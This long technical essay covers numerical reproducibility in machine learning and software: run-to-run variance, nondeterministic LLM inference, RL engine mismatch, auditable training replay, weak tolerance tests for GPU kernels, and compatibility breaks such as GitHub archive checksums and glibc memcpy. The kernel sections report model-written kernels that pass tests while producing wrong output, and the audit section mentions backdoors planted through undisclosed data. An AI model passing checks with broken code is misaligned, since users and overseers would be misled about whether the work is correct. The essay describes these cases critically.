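|---|---|---|
| All starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Rounding in the GPU library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All random sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Such a change could turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs that differed only in this way, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly after three passes through the data and the other 31%. By the end of training, their accuracies were 90.12% and 90.0%. The same experiment on a linear model, which has no hidden layers, changed no predictions, but adding one hidden layer brought back the variation between runs.

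Removing one source of variation therefore helps little if others remain. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the standard deviation with both varying would have been about 0.0105. Each figure comes from only five models, so the estimates are rough.

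*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) repeated the one-bit experiment and found that the result depends on how long training lasts. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that it also depends on when the change is made. With all other randomness removed, changing one weight early in training reliably sent two runs to different solutions, but the same change later did not. Networks already trained on other data were far more stable than new ones, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

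### What is "the original accuracy"?

Suppose a user's image classifier scored 90.2%. An agent tidies the training code and retrains the model, which now scores 89.8%, and the user asks for the original accuracy back. If the old weights are still on disk, the agent can restore them and recover the original model. If they are gone, restoring the old code and retraining will probably give a third score. Reusing the old random seed will reliably reproduce the original model only if everything else that affects the bits is also unchanged.

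A gap of 0.4 points between two runs is unremarkable if runs have a standard deviation of 0.26 points, as in Summers and Dinneen's experiment, because the difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.37. The formula for comparing climate simulations also applies to training runs, so detecting a true drop of 0.26 points with 80% power would take about 16 runs of each version.

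The agent could instead try new seeds until one scores 90.2%, but that would recover the number without making the model any better. Jordan trained a classifier 60,000 times and found a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. He then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

Jordan's explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent mistakes on different images, so a run's score varies like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If a share εᵢ of runs gets image *i* wrong, the variance of the error rate over *n* images should be

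(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)]

The predicted standard deviation was 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan found that some runs really are better than others in less stable settings, both when adapting BERT-Large, an older language model, to new tasks and when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

Two models with the same accuracy can make different predictions. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, the models from two training runs typically disagreed on about one image in ten. A user who has checked particular predictions by hand, or built other software around them, needs the old weights. If the agent can only offer a retrained model, it should tell the user that.

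### Why answers change at temperature zero

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but it often doesn't.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the unpredictable order in which GPU threads finish, a common explanation for this nondeterminism, is usually not the cause. The routines that run a language model rarely let the order of addition depend on which thread finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time.

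The differences come from how busy the server is. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. When the batch is large, each GPU core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. With a small batch, this would leave cores idle, so the routine may split each row among several cores and combine their subtotals. Batch size therefore affects the order of addition, which affects the last bits of the probabilities. The same requests in the same batches would get the same answers, but a user can't control what other people send.

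Small differences in bits can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

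The lab fixed this by making the routines batch-invariant, so that the order of addition for one request doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. For matrix multiplication, it divided the work the same way for every batch size, which made that step about 20% slower. Attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, was harder. The usual routine chooses the number of groups to split those tokens into based on how much work the GPU has. It might split 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250, for example. The batch-invariant version fixes the group size instead. If that size is 256, it always splits 1,000 tokens into three groups of 256 and a remainder of 232.

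With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the routines and 26 without them. An earlier version of the routines took 55 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, for a version built into the serving program SGLang. This version also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable at higher temperatures too.

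The effect can change a model's accuracy as well as its wording. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a model with seven billion weights, whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the batch size, number of GPUs and type of GPU.

If a user complains that a chatbot's answers changed after an agent edited its code, the agent should first send the same prompt to the old version many times while the machine handles other requests. If the old version's answers also vary, one changed answer is weak evidence that the edit caused the change. A test on an idle machine could be misleading, because every batch would contain a single request and the answers might all match.

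### When two engines must agree

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The software is usually split into a generation engine, which writes the answers, and a training engine, which recalculates each token's probability before adjusting the weights. Both use the same weights, but each divides the calculation among GPUs in the way that is fastest for its own job, so they add numbers in different orders.

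Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, measure the mismatch for each token as

δ = log(probability in the training engine) − log(probability in the generation engine)

Many training methods weight a token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Before the first update this ratio should be exactly 1, but the mismatch makes it e^δ. Zhu and colleagues found that a typical mismatch was 65–96% as large as the change in a token's probability from one training step, which is the change the ratio is supposed to measure.

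These errors don't average out. The generation engine more often samples tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the training engine does, so δ is slightly negative on average. The ratios multiply over a whole answer, so if δ averaged −0.001, the combined ratio after 1,000 tokens would be e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

Keeping the engines within a small tolerance of each other wouldn't solve the problem. When Zhu and colleagues changed one input number for one token by a single rounding unit, the probabilities of later tokens shifted by 69–91% of the usual mismatch between the engines.

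Their system, Unimatch, lets each engine divide the work in its own way but removes the floating-point additions that depend on the division. Where possible, each GPU calculates some of the sums in full instead of a part of every sum, so the engine only has to put the results side by side. Elsewhere, the GPUs convert numbers to integers before adding them, much as the summing program could add thousandths. Both engines must use the same scale and choose it before all the numbers exist. For attention, Unimatch bases the scale on the block of text containing the current token, which is available to both engines from the start.

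Zhu and colleagues tested it by training a model with 30 billion weights for 300 steps. AIME 2024 is a set of math competition problems.

| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy at step 300 | Time per step, compared with unmodified engines |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified engines | 2.2% | The same |
| One correction for the mismatch | 4.0% | 15–21% longer |
| Several corrections, starting at step 200 | 35.8% | 35–47% longer |
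| Unimatch | 36.7% | Between 2% shorter and 4% longer |

Unimatch's two engines gave identical probabilities for all 16.6 billion tokens, while the unmodified engines gave different probabilities for 88.2% of their tokens. Training went about equally well with and without Unimatch for the first 120 steps, so a short comparison would have shown no problem. The unmodified run then fell slightly behind and collapsed after step 224.

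Zhu and colleagues ran each method only once. The combined corrections also prevented the collapse, without making the bits identical. In Thinking Machines Lab's smaller experiment, training collapsed when nothing corrected the mismatch, but went smoothly with either a single correction or identical bits. Identical bits therefore look dependable, but not always necessary. The main argument for Unimatch is that it adds so little time. An earlier system that made both engines follow one agreed order reduced training speed by up to 91%. Unimatch does need more memory, with peak use 21–34% higher in one long training step.

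Two engines can agree without reproducing earlier results. Unimatch's engines match each other but don't reproduce the bits of the unmodified engines, so an agent that installed Unimatch to stabilise training still couldn't exactly recreate a run from before the change.

### Replaying a training step

An auditor may want to check that a developer trained a model on the data it declared. Donaghy and colleagues argue that approximate checks are not enough, because a few undisclosed examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. OPEN-1B therefore lets an auditor replay a training step and compare the result with the original bit for bit.

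The original training used 48 GPUs. An auditor's single computer does the work of each GPU in turn, adds the results in the same order as the original cluster, and updates the weights. It then compares a hash of the result with the published hash. This works on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips.

Getting identical bits required other changes besides fixing the order of addition. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software has to do the same on all hardware. Manufacturers' random number generators give different numbers from the same seed, so OPEN-1B calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence. The order of the training data also can't depend on the number of GPUs.

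All of this made training about five times slower than an optimised version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Part of OPEN-1B's speed came from 8-bit arithmetic, and with the 16-bit arithmetic used in the PyTorch version, the reproducible software was almost nine times slower than PyTorch. Calculating a hash after every step took about six seconds of a typical 28-second step. Donaghy and colleagues could train OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much text as the comparable model OLMo 2 1B, and its average benchmark score was 25.4, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

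Exact replay also helped the developers restart the run, which engineering problems split into seven segments. At each restart, they went back to a saved checkpoint, repeated some steps, and compared the new hashes with the earlier ones to confirm that they had restored the whole state of the calculation, including its place in the data.

An audit can show that the published calculation produced the published weights, but not that the data was unbiased or that the software was correct. One person can't realistically replay all 80,957 steps, so the plan relies on many people checking different ones.

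### Reproducing a financial calculation

A bank or trading firm may have to show how it arrived at a past risk figure or trade. In *Mojo*, Han (2026) added up 100,000 artificial risk figures, dividing the work in 200 different ways, and got eight different totals. They differed by at most 0.00085 on a total of about 590 billion. Adding the figures in a fixed order gave the same total every time.

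A last-digit difference matters more when a result feeds into later decisions. In a backtest, a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed in the past, each day's holdings depend on the day before. A last-digit difference between two runs can move a price across the threshold for a sale in only one of them, and their holdings then differ from that day on.

Han calls bit-for-bit identity a regulatory requirement, but he bases this on the need for a clean audit trail rather than on the wording of a rule. An agent should therefore ask what the firm has to reproduce. Keeping the original output may be enough if the firm only has to show what it reported. To show that the output follows from the inputs, it also needs the old code, data and software versions, and an agreed standard for comparing results.

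The slowdown from requiring identical bits depends on the calculation. Han says that PyTorch's deterministic mode makes programs two to five times slower and stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. Making a plain risk total reproducible takes much less extra time, since fixing the order of a sum added at most a few percent to the running time in GPU tests by Shanmugavelu and colleagues.

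### When lower precision exposes a real fault

Numerical differences are so common that developers can get used to ignoring them. Thinking Machines Lab warns against simply raising the tolerance when a test fails, because the difference may come from a bug. Donaghy and colleagues found two such bugs after they switched much of OPEN-1B's training to 8-bit arithmetic. In both cases, the warning sign was a growing gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight.

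The first fault appeared after about 116 billion tokens, when the gradient began to rise slowly and steadily. An 8-bit attention routine was returning gradients of exactly zero for one group of weights, and another part of the model had kept growing to compensate. The team rescaled the gradients so that they no longer vanished and removed the part that had been growing.

The second fault appeared after only about 2,000 training steps. An 8-bit number has at most 256 levels, and the step size sets the distance between them. Training adjusted the step sizes along with the weights, and small adjustments in the same direction added up. Eventually a step size could exceed the whole range of the weights it applied to, leaving mostly rounding error.

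To find the cause, the team replaced one component at a time. Changing the order of addition, the data sampler or the learning rate made no difference, but replacing the 8-bit layers with 16-bit ones solved the problem. The team kept the 8-bit layers but recalculated the step sizes from the current weights at every training step. This added about 2% to the training time, whereas going back to 16 bits would have added about 70%.

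Harmless rounding errors usually vary in sign and stay small. These faults repeatedly caused errors in the same direction, and each had a specific cause that the team could repair. The second fault affected only the first block of the network, while the other blocks trained normally.

Even after the repairs, 8-bit training was not equivalent to 16-bit training. On the same data in the same order, the losses slowly drifted apart and differed by about 0.2 after 400 billion tokens. The standard deviation between seeds in the smaller language models was about 0.008. The models are too different for an exact comparison, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If an agent switches a training run to 8-bit arithmetic and the user later wants the original back, the agent has to restore both the old setting and the full training state, including the weights, from a checkpoint saved before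 the switch.

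## What does passing a tolerance test prove?

An agent that rewrites a numerical routine usually checks the new version by running it and the old one on the same inputs, and accepts it if the outputs are close enough. A pass shows that those outputs were within the tolerance. Whether it shows much more depends on the tolerance, the inputs and the reference. Most of the recent evidence comes from GPU kernels, the routines that run on the GPU. Language models now write many of these kernels, which are accepted or rejected based on automatic tests.

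### The usual rule

Most numerical software compares a new value *x* with a reference value *y* by the rule

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol × |y|

where atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. An array passes only if every element does. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, sets atol to 10⁻⁸ and rtol to 10⁻⁵ unless the programmer chooses other values. Tests of GPU code often use 0.01 for both. The table shows the largest difference that each setting accepts.

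| Reference value | atol = 10⁻⁸, rtol = 10⁻⁵ | atol = rtol = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 204,815,963 | 2,048 | 2,048,160 |
| 0.0000025 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 |

For a large value, almost all of the allowance comes from rtol. With NumPy's defaults, the summing program's new routine could skip about 100 of the ten million readings and still pass. For a small value, almost all of the allowance comes from atol, and 0.01 is 4,000 times as large as 0.0000025. When the reference is exactly zero, only atol is left, and without it the rule would reject a result of 10⁻²⁰. According to NumPy's documentation, the default atol doesn't suit numbers much smaller than one.

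The rule is also asymmetric. The allowance grows with |y|, so *y* should be the trusted value. If the agent swaps the two values, a result that is far too large increases its own allowance.

### An all-zero answer that passes

KernelBench is a benchmark that tests how well language models write fast GPU replacements for PyTorch operations. It runs each replacement on five random inputs of one fixed size and compares the outputs with PyTorch's. Its original tolerance was 0.01 for both atol and rtol. A later version uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and keeps 0.01 for 16-bit ones.

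One KernelBench problem applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. Softmax turns a row into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the average correct value is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. A kernel that returns only zeros is therefore wrong by about 0.0000025 per element on average, and it passes at either tolerance. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that of the 60 problems they checked, zeros would pass 4 at the looser tolerance and 2 at the tighter one.

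In Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments, two model-written kernels passed the softmax problem with wrong output, which adding up a single row would have revealed. One kernel cut each row into 384 pieces and applied softmax to each piece separately, so the rows added up to 384 instead of 1. The researchers believed for two days that this was their best result. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output, and they investigated it only because its apparent 283-fold speedup was physically impossible.

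### How many faults get through?

Four studies measured what simple tolerance tests miss. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) and *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in correct kernels. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) and *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) ran stricter tests on kernels that had already been through a simple one.

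| Study | Kernels | What the stricter tests varied | What the simple test let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar | 9 with planted bugs, 15 correct | Input size, input values, number format | All 9 bugs |
| Du and colleagues | 7,384, each with one planted fault | Inputs chosen to expose particular kinds of fault | 1,248 faults (16.9%) |
| Shah and Shrestha | 2,638 that another system had accepted | Size, format, extreme values, repeated runs | 1,487 kernels that failed a stricter test |
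| Li and colleagues | 548 that passed on five random inputs | Input values, number format | 136 that failed with 32-bit numbers, and 362 that failed only with 16-bit ones |

Tolerance tests miss some kinds of fault far more often than others. KernelBench's test missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults that Du and colleagues planted, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, but 78.6% of the faults that reduced precision. The low-precision versions were not safe replacements. A loose tolerance is meant to allow some loss of precision, but each of these faults caused errors above the same tolerance on some other valid input.

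Adding more random inputs of the same kind exposes few additional failures. Among the 838 kernels that Li and colleagues started with, five random inputs exposed 177 failures and 32 random inputs exposed 179. Using 32 inputs with zeros, extreme values and other special cases exposed 309. Du and colleagues explain that more random inputs don't help because KernelBench draws them all from between 0 and 1, so a kernel that should replace negative numbers with zero can skip that step and pass every time.

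Input size matters because GPU kernels process data in blocks, and the last block may be only partly full. One bug that Sarkar planted in a softmax mishandled that last block. The softmax failed none of ten tests at regular sizes and six of ten tests at irregular sizes. The bug appeared with rows of 3 numbers but not with rows of 256, which fill their blocks exactly.

Sarkar planted the bugs himself, so his result does not measure how common such bugs are. The result also depends on how the simple test is set up. Sarkar later extended the collection to 10 bugs and 16 correct kernels, and Li and colleagues ran several tests on it. Their version of the simple test, with five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, caught all 10 bugs with no false alarms.

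Shah and Shrestha's failure rates depend on what they count as a failure. Of the 2,638 accepted kernels, 62.1% failed at least one stricter test, and 39.5% failed in a way that would fail at any tolerance. Most of the second group returned an ordinary number when the input contained "not a number" (NaN) or infinity, whereas PyTorch passed that value on to the output. Without the test for this, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%.

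Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement should behave like the operation it replaces, even if the kernel's author never meant to handle such inputs. A user of the summing program might agree, because if a broken sensor reports NaN, the old loop's total becomes NaN and somebody notices. A new routine that skips NaN prints a believable total, and no test on clean data will reveal the difference.

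Some of the other failures are also debatable. One test required identical bits on five repeated runs, which a correct GPU program can fail if it adds numbers in a varying order. Shah and Shrestha checked 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be broken, 8 to be real failures that depended on the tolerance, and 7 to be outside the scope of the tests. Similarly, 362 kernels in Li and colleagues' study failed only with 16-bit numbers. Of these, 359 didn't run on 16-bit numbers at all, and in most cases nobody had promised that they would.

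### When correct code fails

A tight tolerance can reject correct code, especially in low precision. *MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha et al., 2026), a paper on agents that write GPU code in separate pieces, tested this on the attention step of a small language model. The experiment used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. With an absolute tolerance of 0.001, the test rejected all 20 correct outputs. With 0.01, it accepted all 20 but missed two of five planted bugs.

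One of the missed bugs skipped the usual softmax step of subtracting the largest number in a row before calculating exponentials. The subtraction makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but without it the exponentials can overflow on a computer, though only for large inputs. The other bug added up products in 16 bits instead of 32.

The tolerance that worked for attention failed on the next part of the model, where 0.01 again rejected every correct output. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 let the correct outputs pass, but also two of six bugs. Even for a single operation, the normal error depends on the data. When Yoo and colleagues multiplied 1,024 × 1,024 matrices in bfloat16, the largest error was about 0.00005 for inputs around 0.01, about 0.5 for inputs around 1, and between 1,000 and 2,000 for inputs between −100 and 100.

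Sometimes the reference is less accurate than the code under test. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives an example from Liger, a library of GPU kernels. Liger calculated one value as 0.00146484, and the correct answer was about 0.00146491. PyTorch's bfloat16 reference gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, so the better result failed the comparison. In the study, 24% of the correct Liger runs failed under PyTorch's default tolerances.

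Du and colleagues found two KernelBench problems on which PyTorch's 32-bit result differs from a 64-bit version of the same calculation by more than the benchmark's tolerance. A kernel's score on those problems can't be used to judge whether it is correct.

Programmers often respond to false alarms by loosening the tolerance. Shi searched the histories of 11 GPU libraries and estimated that their developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a program for running language models, allowed errors of up to 0.5 plus half the reference value. The test missed a bug that corrupted outputs, partly because this tolerance was so loose and partly because the test checked only a small part of each output.

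### Better tests

Comparing both versions with a more precise reference shows which one is wrong. For GPU code, this usually means repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic. For the summing program, the agent could use the exact integer sum described earlier.

The choice of inputs matters more than their number. Du and colleagues found that two well-chosen inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the faults they had planted, while KernelBench's five random inputs caught 83.1%. Pairs chosen using only half of the faults still caught 94.8% of the other half. The best pair was often one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. The random input was worth keeping because 90 faults showed up only on random data.

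Harsh inputs can also cause false alarms. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published test method that uses numbers of very different sizes, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times, because when large numbers nearly cancel, the rounding error can exceed the tolerance. An agent should therefore first run a known correct version through the same test and discard any input on which that version fails.

Non-finite values need a separate check. The agent can put NaN and infinity at known positions in the input and compare where they appear in the two outputs. By default, NumPy's comparison treats two NaNs as different, so it reports a failure even when both versions correctly return NaN.

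In a calculation with several stages, later stages can hide an earlier error. Yoo and colleagues checked each stage of the attention step separately and based each tolerance on the errors in 20 correct runs. These checks caught the missing softmax safety step in 12 of 20 runs, while checking only the final output had caught it in none. They rejected no correct outputs, but still missed the bug that summed values in 16-bit precision.

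Shi calculates the tolerance instead of choosing it. With his tool, numoracle, the tester writes a short reference program and marks where the kernel rounds and to which format. The tool runs the reference on the actual test inputs in 64-bit arithmetic and estimates how far rounding could move each output. The resulting tolerance is wide for a sum with heavy cancellation, much as in the error bounds for sums described earlier, and narrow for a simple product.

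The tool also has to track which errors are shared. Suppose a program multiplies 4,096 ones by 1.005859375 in bfloat16 and adds up the results. The format rounds the multiplier to 1.0078125, so every product has the same error and the total is too high by exactly 8. If the tool treated the 4,096 errors as independent, it would allow a difference of only 1.42 and reject a correct program. It instead treats them as coming from one rounding, so it allows 17.1.

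Numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. On one GPU, it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four common fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. Shi also tried 400 tuned tolerance settings on Liger's kernels. Numoracle caught 50 of the 53 faults there, while the settings that rejected no more than 1% of correct runs on any group of inputs caught at most 31.

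These results depend on knowing where the kernel rounds, which an agent may not be able to find out for a closed library. By default, the tool also assumes that rounding errors average out to zero, which can be false when the data repeats the same value many times. A stricter mode avoids this assumption but catches fewer faults because its allowances are wider. For some extreme inputs, the tool can't calculate a reliable limit and reports the result as inconclusive.

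### What can the agent say after a pass?

Even a perfect tolerance can't expose every fault on a given input. If a test accepts every output that a correct program could produce, it must also accept a faulty program that happens to produce one of them. Shi's example is a routine that divides by √(m + ε), where *m* is the average of the squared inputs and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Putting ε in the wrong place changes ordinary results by about one part in a million, which is less than the normal rounding error in bfloat16. Exposing the mistake requires a different input, such as one where *m* is about as small as ε, because the result can then be wrong by orders of magnitude.

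A useful report therefore states which outputs the agent compared, on which inputs, against what reference and to what tolerance. It should also give the largest difference found, because a user who needs a stricter limit can then judge the result without another test. For the summing program, the agent could write:

"On Monday's file of ten million readings, the new total differs from the old one by 0.000002, which is within the limit I used of 0.001. The old and new totals were identical for files with one reading and with 1,000 readings. I did not test files with missing or invalid readings."

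Saying that the new version is equivalent would claim much more than a passing test shows. For example, it would imply that a broken sensor has the same effect as before. Like a bit-for-bit match, a pass also proves nothing about the new code if that code never ran. Li and colleagues found a file that defined its own GPU routine but called only PyTorch's, so its passing test had compared PyTorch with itself.

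## When has a change that kept the meaning still broken its users?

A new version of a program can pass every comparison its developers ran and still break things for users who depend on a detail that wasn't compared. On 30 January 2023, for example, GitHub began compressing its source-code downloads slightly differently. The files inside were unchanged, but many software builds stopped working, and GitHub undid the change within a day.

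### GitHub's source downloads

GitHub users can download a project's source code as a compressed archive. GitHub makes each archive on request with `git archive`, keeps it for a while and then deletes it. If someone asks for it again, GitHub makes a new one. Keeping every archive would take too much storage, according to GitHub's *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* (2023).

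Git joins the files into a single tar file and then compresses it. It used to run a separate program, gzip, for the compression. Version 2.38 compressed the file internally by default, so that `git archive` would also work on computers without gzip. Compressors can encode the same data in many valid ways, and these two produced different bytes. Schwartz (2023), in *Stability of git-archive, breaking (?) the Github universe, and a possible solution*, told Git's developers that a new download, once decompressed, matched the old tar file byte for byte. Compressing it again with gzip produced the old checksum again, a hash that people record to check a file later.

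Bazel, a tool for building software, relies on such checksums. A Bazel project typically lists a web address and a checksum for each outside library it needs. Bazel stops if the downloaded file doesn't match its checksum, because a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause is a new compressor, a corrupted download or an attack. When GitHub's archives changed, Bazel rejected them, and so did several other package systems.

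GitHub and Bazel's developers understood GitHub's promise differently. GitHub's notice *Git archive checksums may change* said that the company guaranteed stable checksums only for archives that developers upload themselves, not for those it generates automatically. But Bazel's *GitHub Archive Checksum Outage* (2023) says that past discussions with GitHub had led the team to believe the automatic archives were covered too, so the team had recommended them for Bazel's central package registry.

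In *How GitHub's upgrade broke Bazel builds*, Conrod (2023) found no guarantee of stable checksums in GitHub's documentation. Conrod recalled that a GitHub engineer had called them unstable, while product managers and support engineers had called them stable. GitHub later admitted that it hadn't always been clear. Bazel's team had some reason to think GitHub had promised stable checksums, though it had made no formal promise.

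Packagers' dependence on GitHub's archives was visible long before the change. In *Stable archive checksums* (2014), a discussion among developers who package OCaml software, one participant searched 2,383 package files for links to GitHub. The search found 810 that pointed to automatically generated archives and only 10 that pointed to uploaded release files. The participant warned that all 810 checksums would fail if GitHub changed how it made archives. In *github tarballs problematic?*, ng0 (2017) passed a similar warning to another group of packagers. Conrod remembers at least two earlier breaks. GitHub knew that Git's default compression had changed, but it didn't expect the change to affect so many people.

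Bazel could have avoided the failure by checking the extracted files instead of the compressed archive. Conrod argues that this would be less safe, because a malicious archive could exploit a security hole in the extraction software before Bazel had checked anything. Git developer brian m. carlson, who also worked at GitHub, nevertheless suggested that people who need repeatable checksums may have to decompress first. The choice depends on whether the user wants protection from attackers or only the same source files every time.

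On 21 February 2023, GitHub promised to keep the archives byte-for-byte stable for at least a year and to give six months' notice before any later change, unless it had to fix a critical security problem. It also added tests to detect such changes before they reached users. The one-year promise has expired, but a longer-term rule remains in GitHub's *Downloading source code archives*. Under that rule, the archive of a commit always contains the same files, as long as the commit still exists and the repository keeps its name, but the compressed bytes may change after six months' notice.

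GitHub recommends that people who only want the same files request them by commit ID, without a checksum. For people who check archives for security, it recommends uploaded release files. Bazel's team switched its recommendation to release files and planned to make its registry reject links to automatically generated archives.

### Hyrum's law

Conrod calls the failure a classic example of Hyrum's law, the observation that once a system has enough users, each behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever the developers promised. The law is named after Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who found that even the simplest changes to basic code libraries caused failures in distant programs.

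Under Hyrum's law alone, no change would be safe, because even a pure speed improvement alters how long a program takes. Reverting would not be safe either, since anyone who had recorded one of the new checksums on 30 January would have found it wrong after GitHub's rollback. An agent asked to restore old behaviour therefore also has to consider who has started using the new version.

The law can't be used to predict how many people will notice a change or how badly it will affect them. It also applies only when there are enough users, which GitHub has and a private summing program may not. Its best-known examples are changes that broke something, since few people write about an upgrade that nobody noticed, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often a harmless-looking change causes trouble.

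The law is more useful as a reason to check whether anyone depends on a behaviour. The lack of a written promise is weak evidence that nobody does, and in GitHub's case a text search would have found hundreds of packages that did.

Some developers try to stop people from depending on details. The programming language Go varies the order in which programs go through the entries of a map, a kind of table, so that programmers soon notice if their code relies on that order. Conrod suggests doing something similar with GitHub's archives if their format has to change anyway.

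Git's developers disagreed about whether to guarantee that an archive's bytes stay the same. A fix carlson once made to the permissions in the archive format broke kernel.org, the site that distributes Linux, and carlson has since opposed letting people rely on anything Git doesn't explicitly guarantee. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that people will rely on such things anyway. He proposed a `--stable` option, arguing that maintaining it would take far less effort than changing established practices around the world.

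carlson was willing to define a fixed, versioned tar format but not to guarantee the compressed bytes. Compression libraries change, and keeping the old output could mean keeping an old, insecure library. Schwartz proposed choosing the archive format by the date of the commit, so that old commits would always produce their old bytes and new ones could use a better format.

### Flash and the faster memory copy

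GitHub's change broke software that was checking downloads as intended. A 2010 change to glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, broke programs that were using the library incorrectly.

C programs copy blocks of memory with the `memcpy` routine. The Linux manual says that the source and destination should not overlap, and that programmers should use `memmove` if they do. For years `memcpy` had usually copied from the first byte to the last, which happens to work for some overlapping blocks. A new version, meant to be faster on several Intel processors, copied from the last byte to the first.

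That September, JCHuynh (2010), in *Strange sound on mp3 flash website*, reported that Adobe's Flash plugin sounded terrible on the Linux system Fedora 14, though the same plugin had worked on Fedora 13. Other users ruled out the sound driver and the Linux kernel. One of them then tried successive builds of glibc and found that the sound was good with build 2.12.90-3 but corrupted with the next one.

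Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, found the overlapping copies. In one of them, Flash moved 1,280 bytes to a position 1,024 bytes earlier, so the first 256 bytes of the source were also the last 256 bytes of the destination. A forward copy reads those bytes before overwriting them, but a backward copy overwrites them first, so the first 256 bytes of the copied block are wrong. The distortion disappeared while Valgrind was running, probably because Valgrind substitutes its own copying routine.

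Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and Git, had the same problem on his own computer. He didn't dispute that Flash was misusing `memcpy`, but he asked what users gained from the change. He said that Linux kernel developers try to preserve even unintended behaviour that people depend on, unless they have a major reason not to. A glibc developer answered that a faster `memcpy` would help many programs.

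Torvalds then compared glibc's new routine with a simple forward copy of his own. His version was slightly faster when copying the same block repeatedly, and faster in six of ten noisier runs that used different blocks. He tested only one block size, so this doesn't show that the new routine was slower in general. But nobody in that exchange had posted measurements showing that it was faster.

Andreas Schwab, who maintained Fedora's glibc package, replied that the fault lay with software that broke well-known rules. In *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, a message to Fedora's developers, de Goede (2010) agreed that glibc's developers were technically correct but pointed out that the sound was still broken. In a Fedora ticket with the same title, one participant argued that Fedora had never supported proprietary software. Users could switch to the 32-bit plugin or replace `memcpy`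 themselves.

Developers could have found the misuse in advance by running Valgrind, which is how people had caught the same mistake by Torvalds in Git. But Flash was closed-source, so glibc's developers couldn't search its code as the OCaml packagers had searched their links.

In *memcpy acts randomly (and differently) with overlapping areas*, Torvalds (2011) asked glibc's developers that February to make `memcpy` safe for overlapping blocks. They did so only for existing programs. A compiled program records which version of a library routine it was built with, and glibc can supply a different routine for each version. From glibc 2.14, programs built with the old `memcpy` got one that handles overlaps, while newly built programs got the fast one.

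This repair could cause problems for an agent trying to revert a program. If the agent restores the old source code and compiles it on a newer system, the program will use the new `memcpy`, and any overlapping copies may fail again. Restoring the old compiled file avoids this because the program keeps using the safe version. Several people objected to the repair because recompiling a program could bring the failure back. Ulrich Drepper, the glibc maintainer who proposed the repair, said that anyone who rebuilds a program should test it again.

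### NumPy's promise about random numbers

Unlike GitHub's and glibc's developers, NumPy's developers had explicitly promised to keep a result exactly the same. *NEP 19 — Random number generator policy* (Kern, 2018) traces the promise to November 2008. A user wanted to be able to reproduce the simulations behind a scientific paper years later, using whatever version of NumPy was then current. The developers agreed that the same seed and sequence of calls would always give the same random numbers, except for rounding differences and corrections of wrong values.

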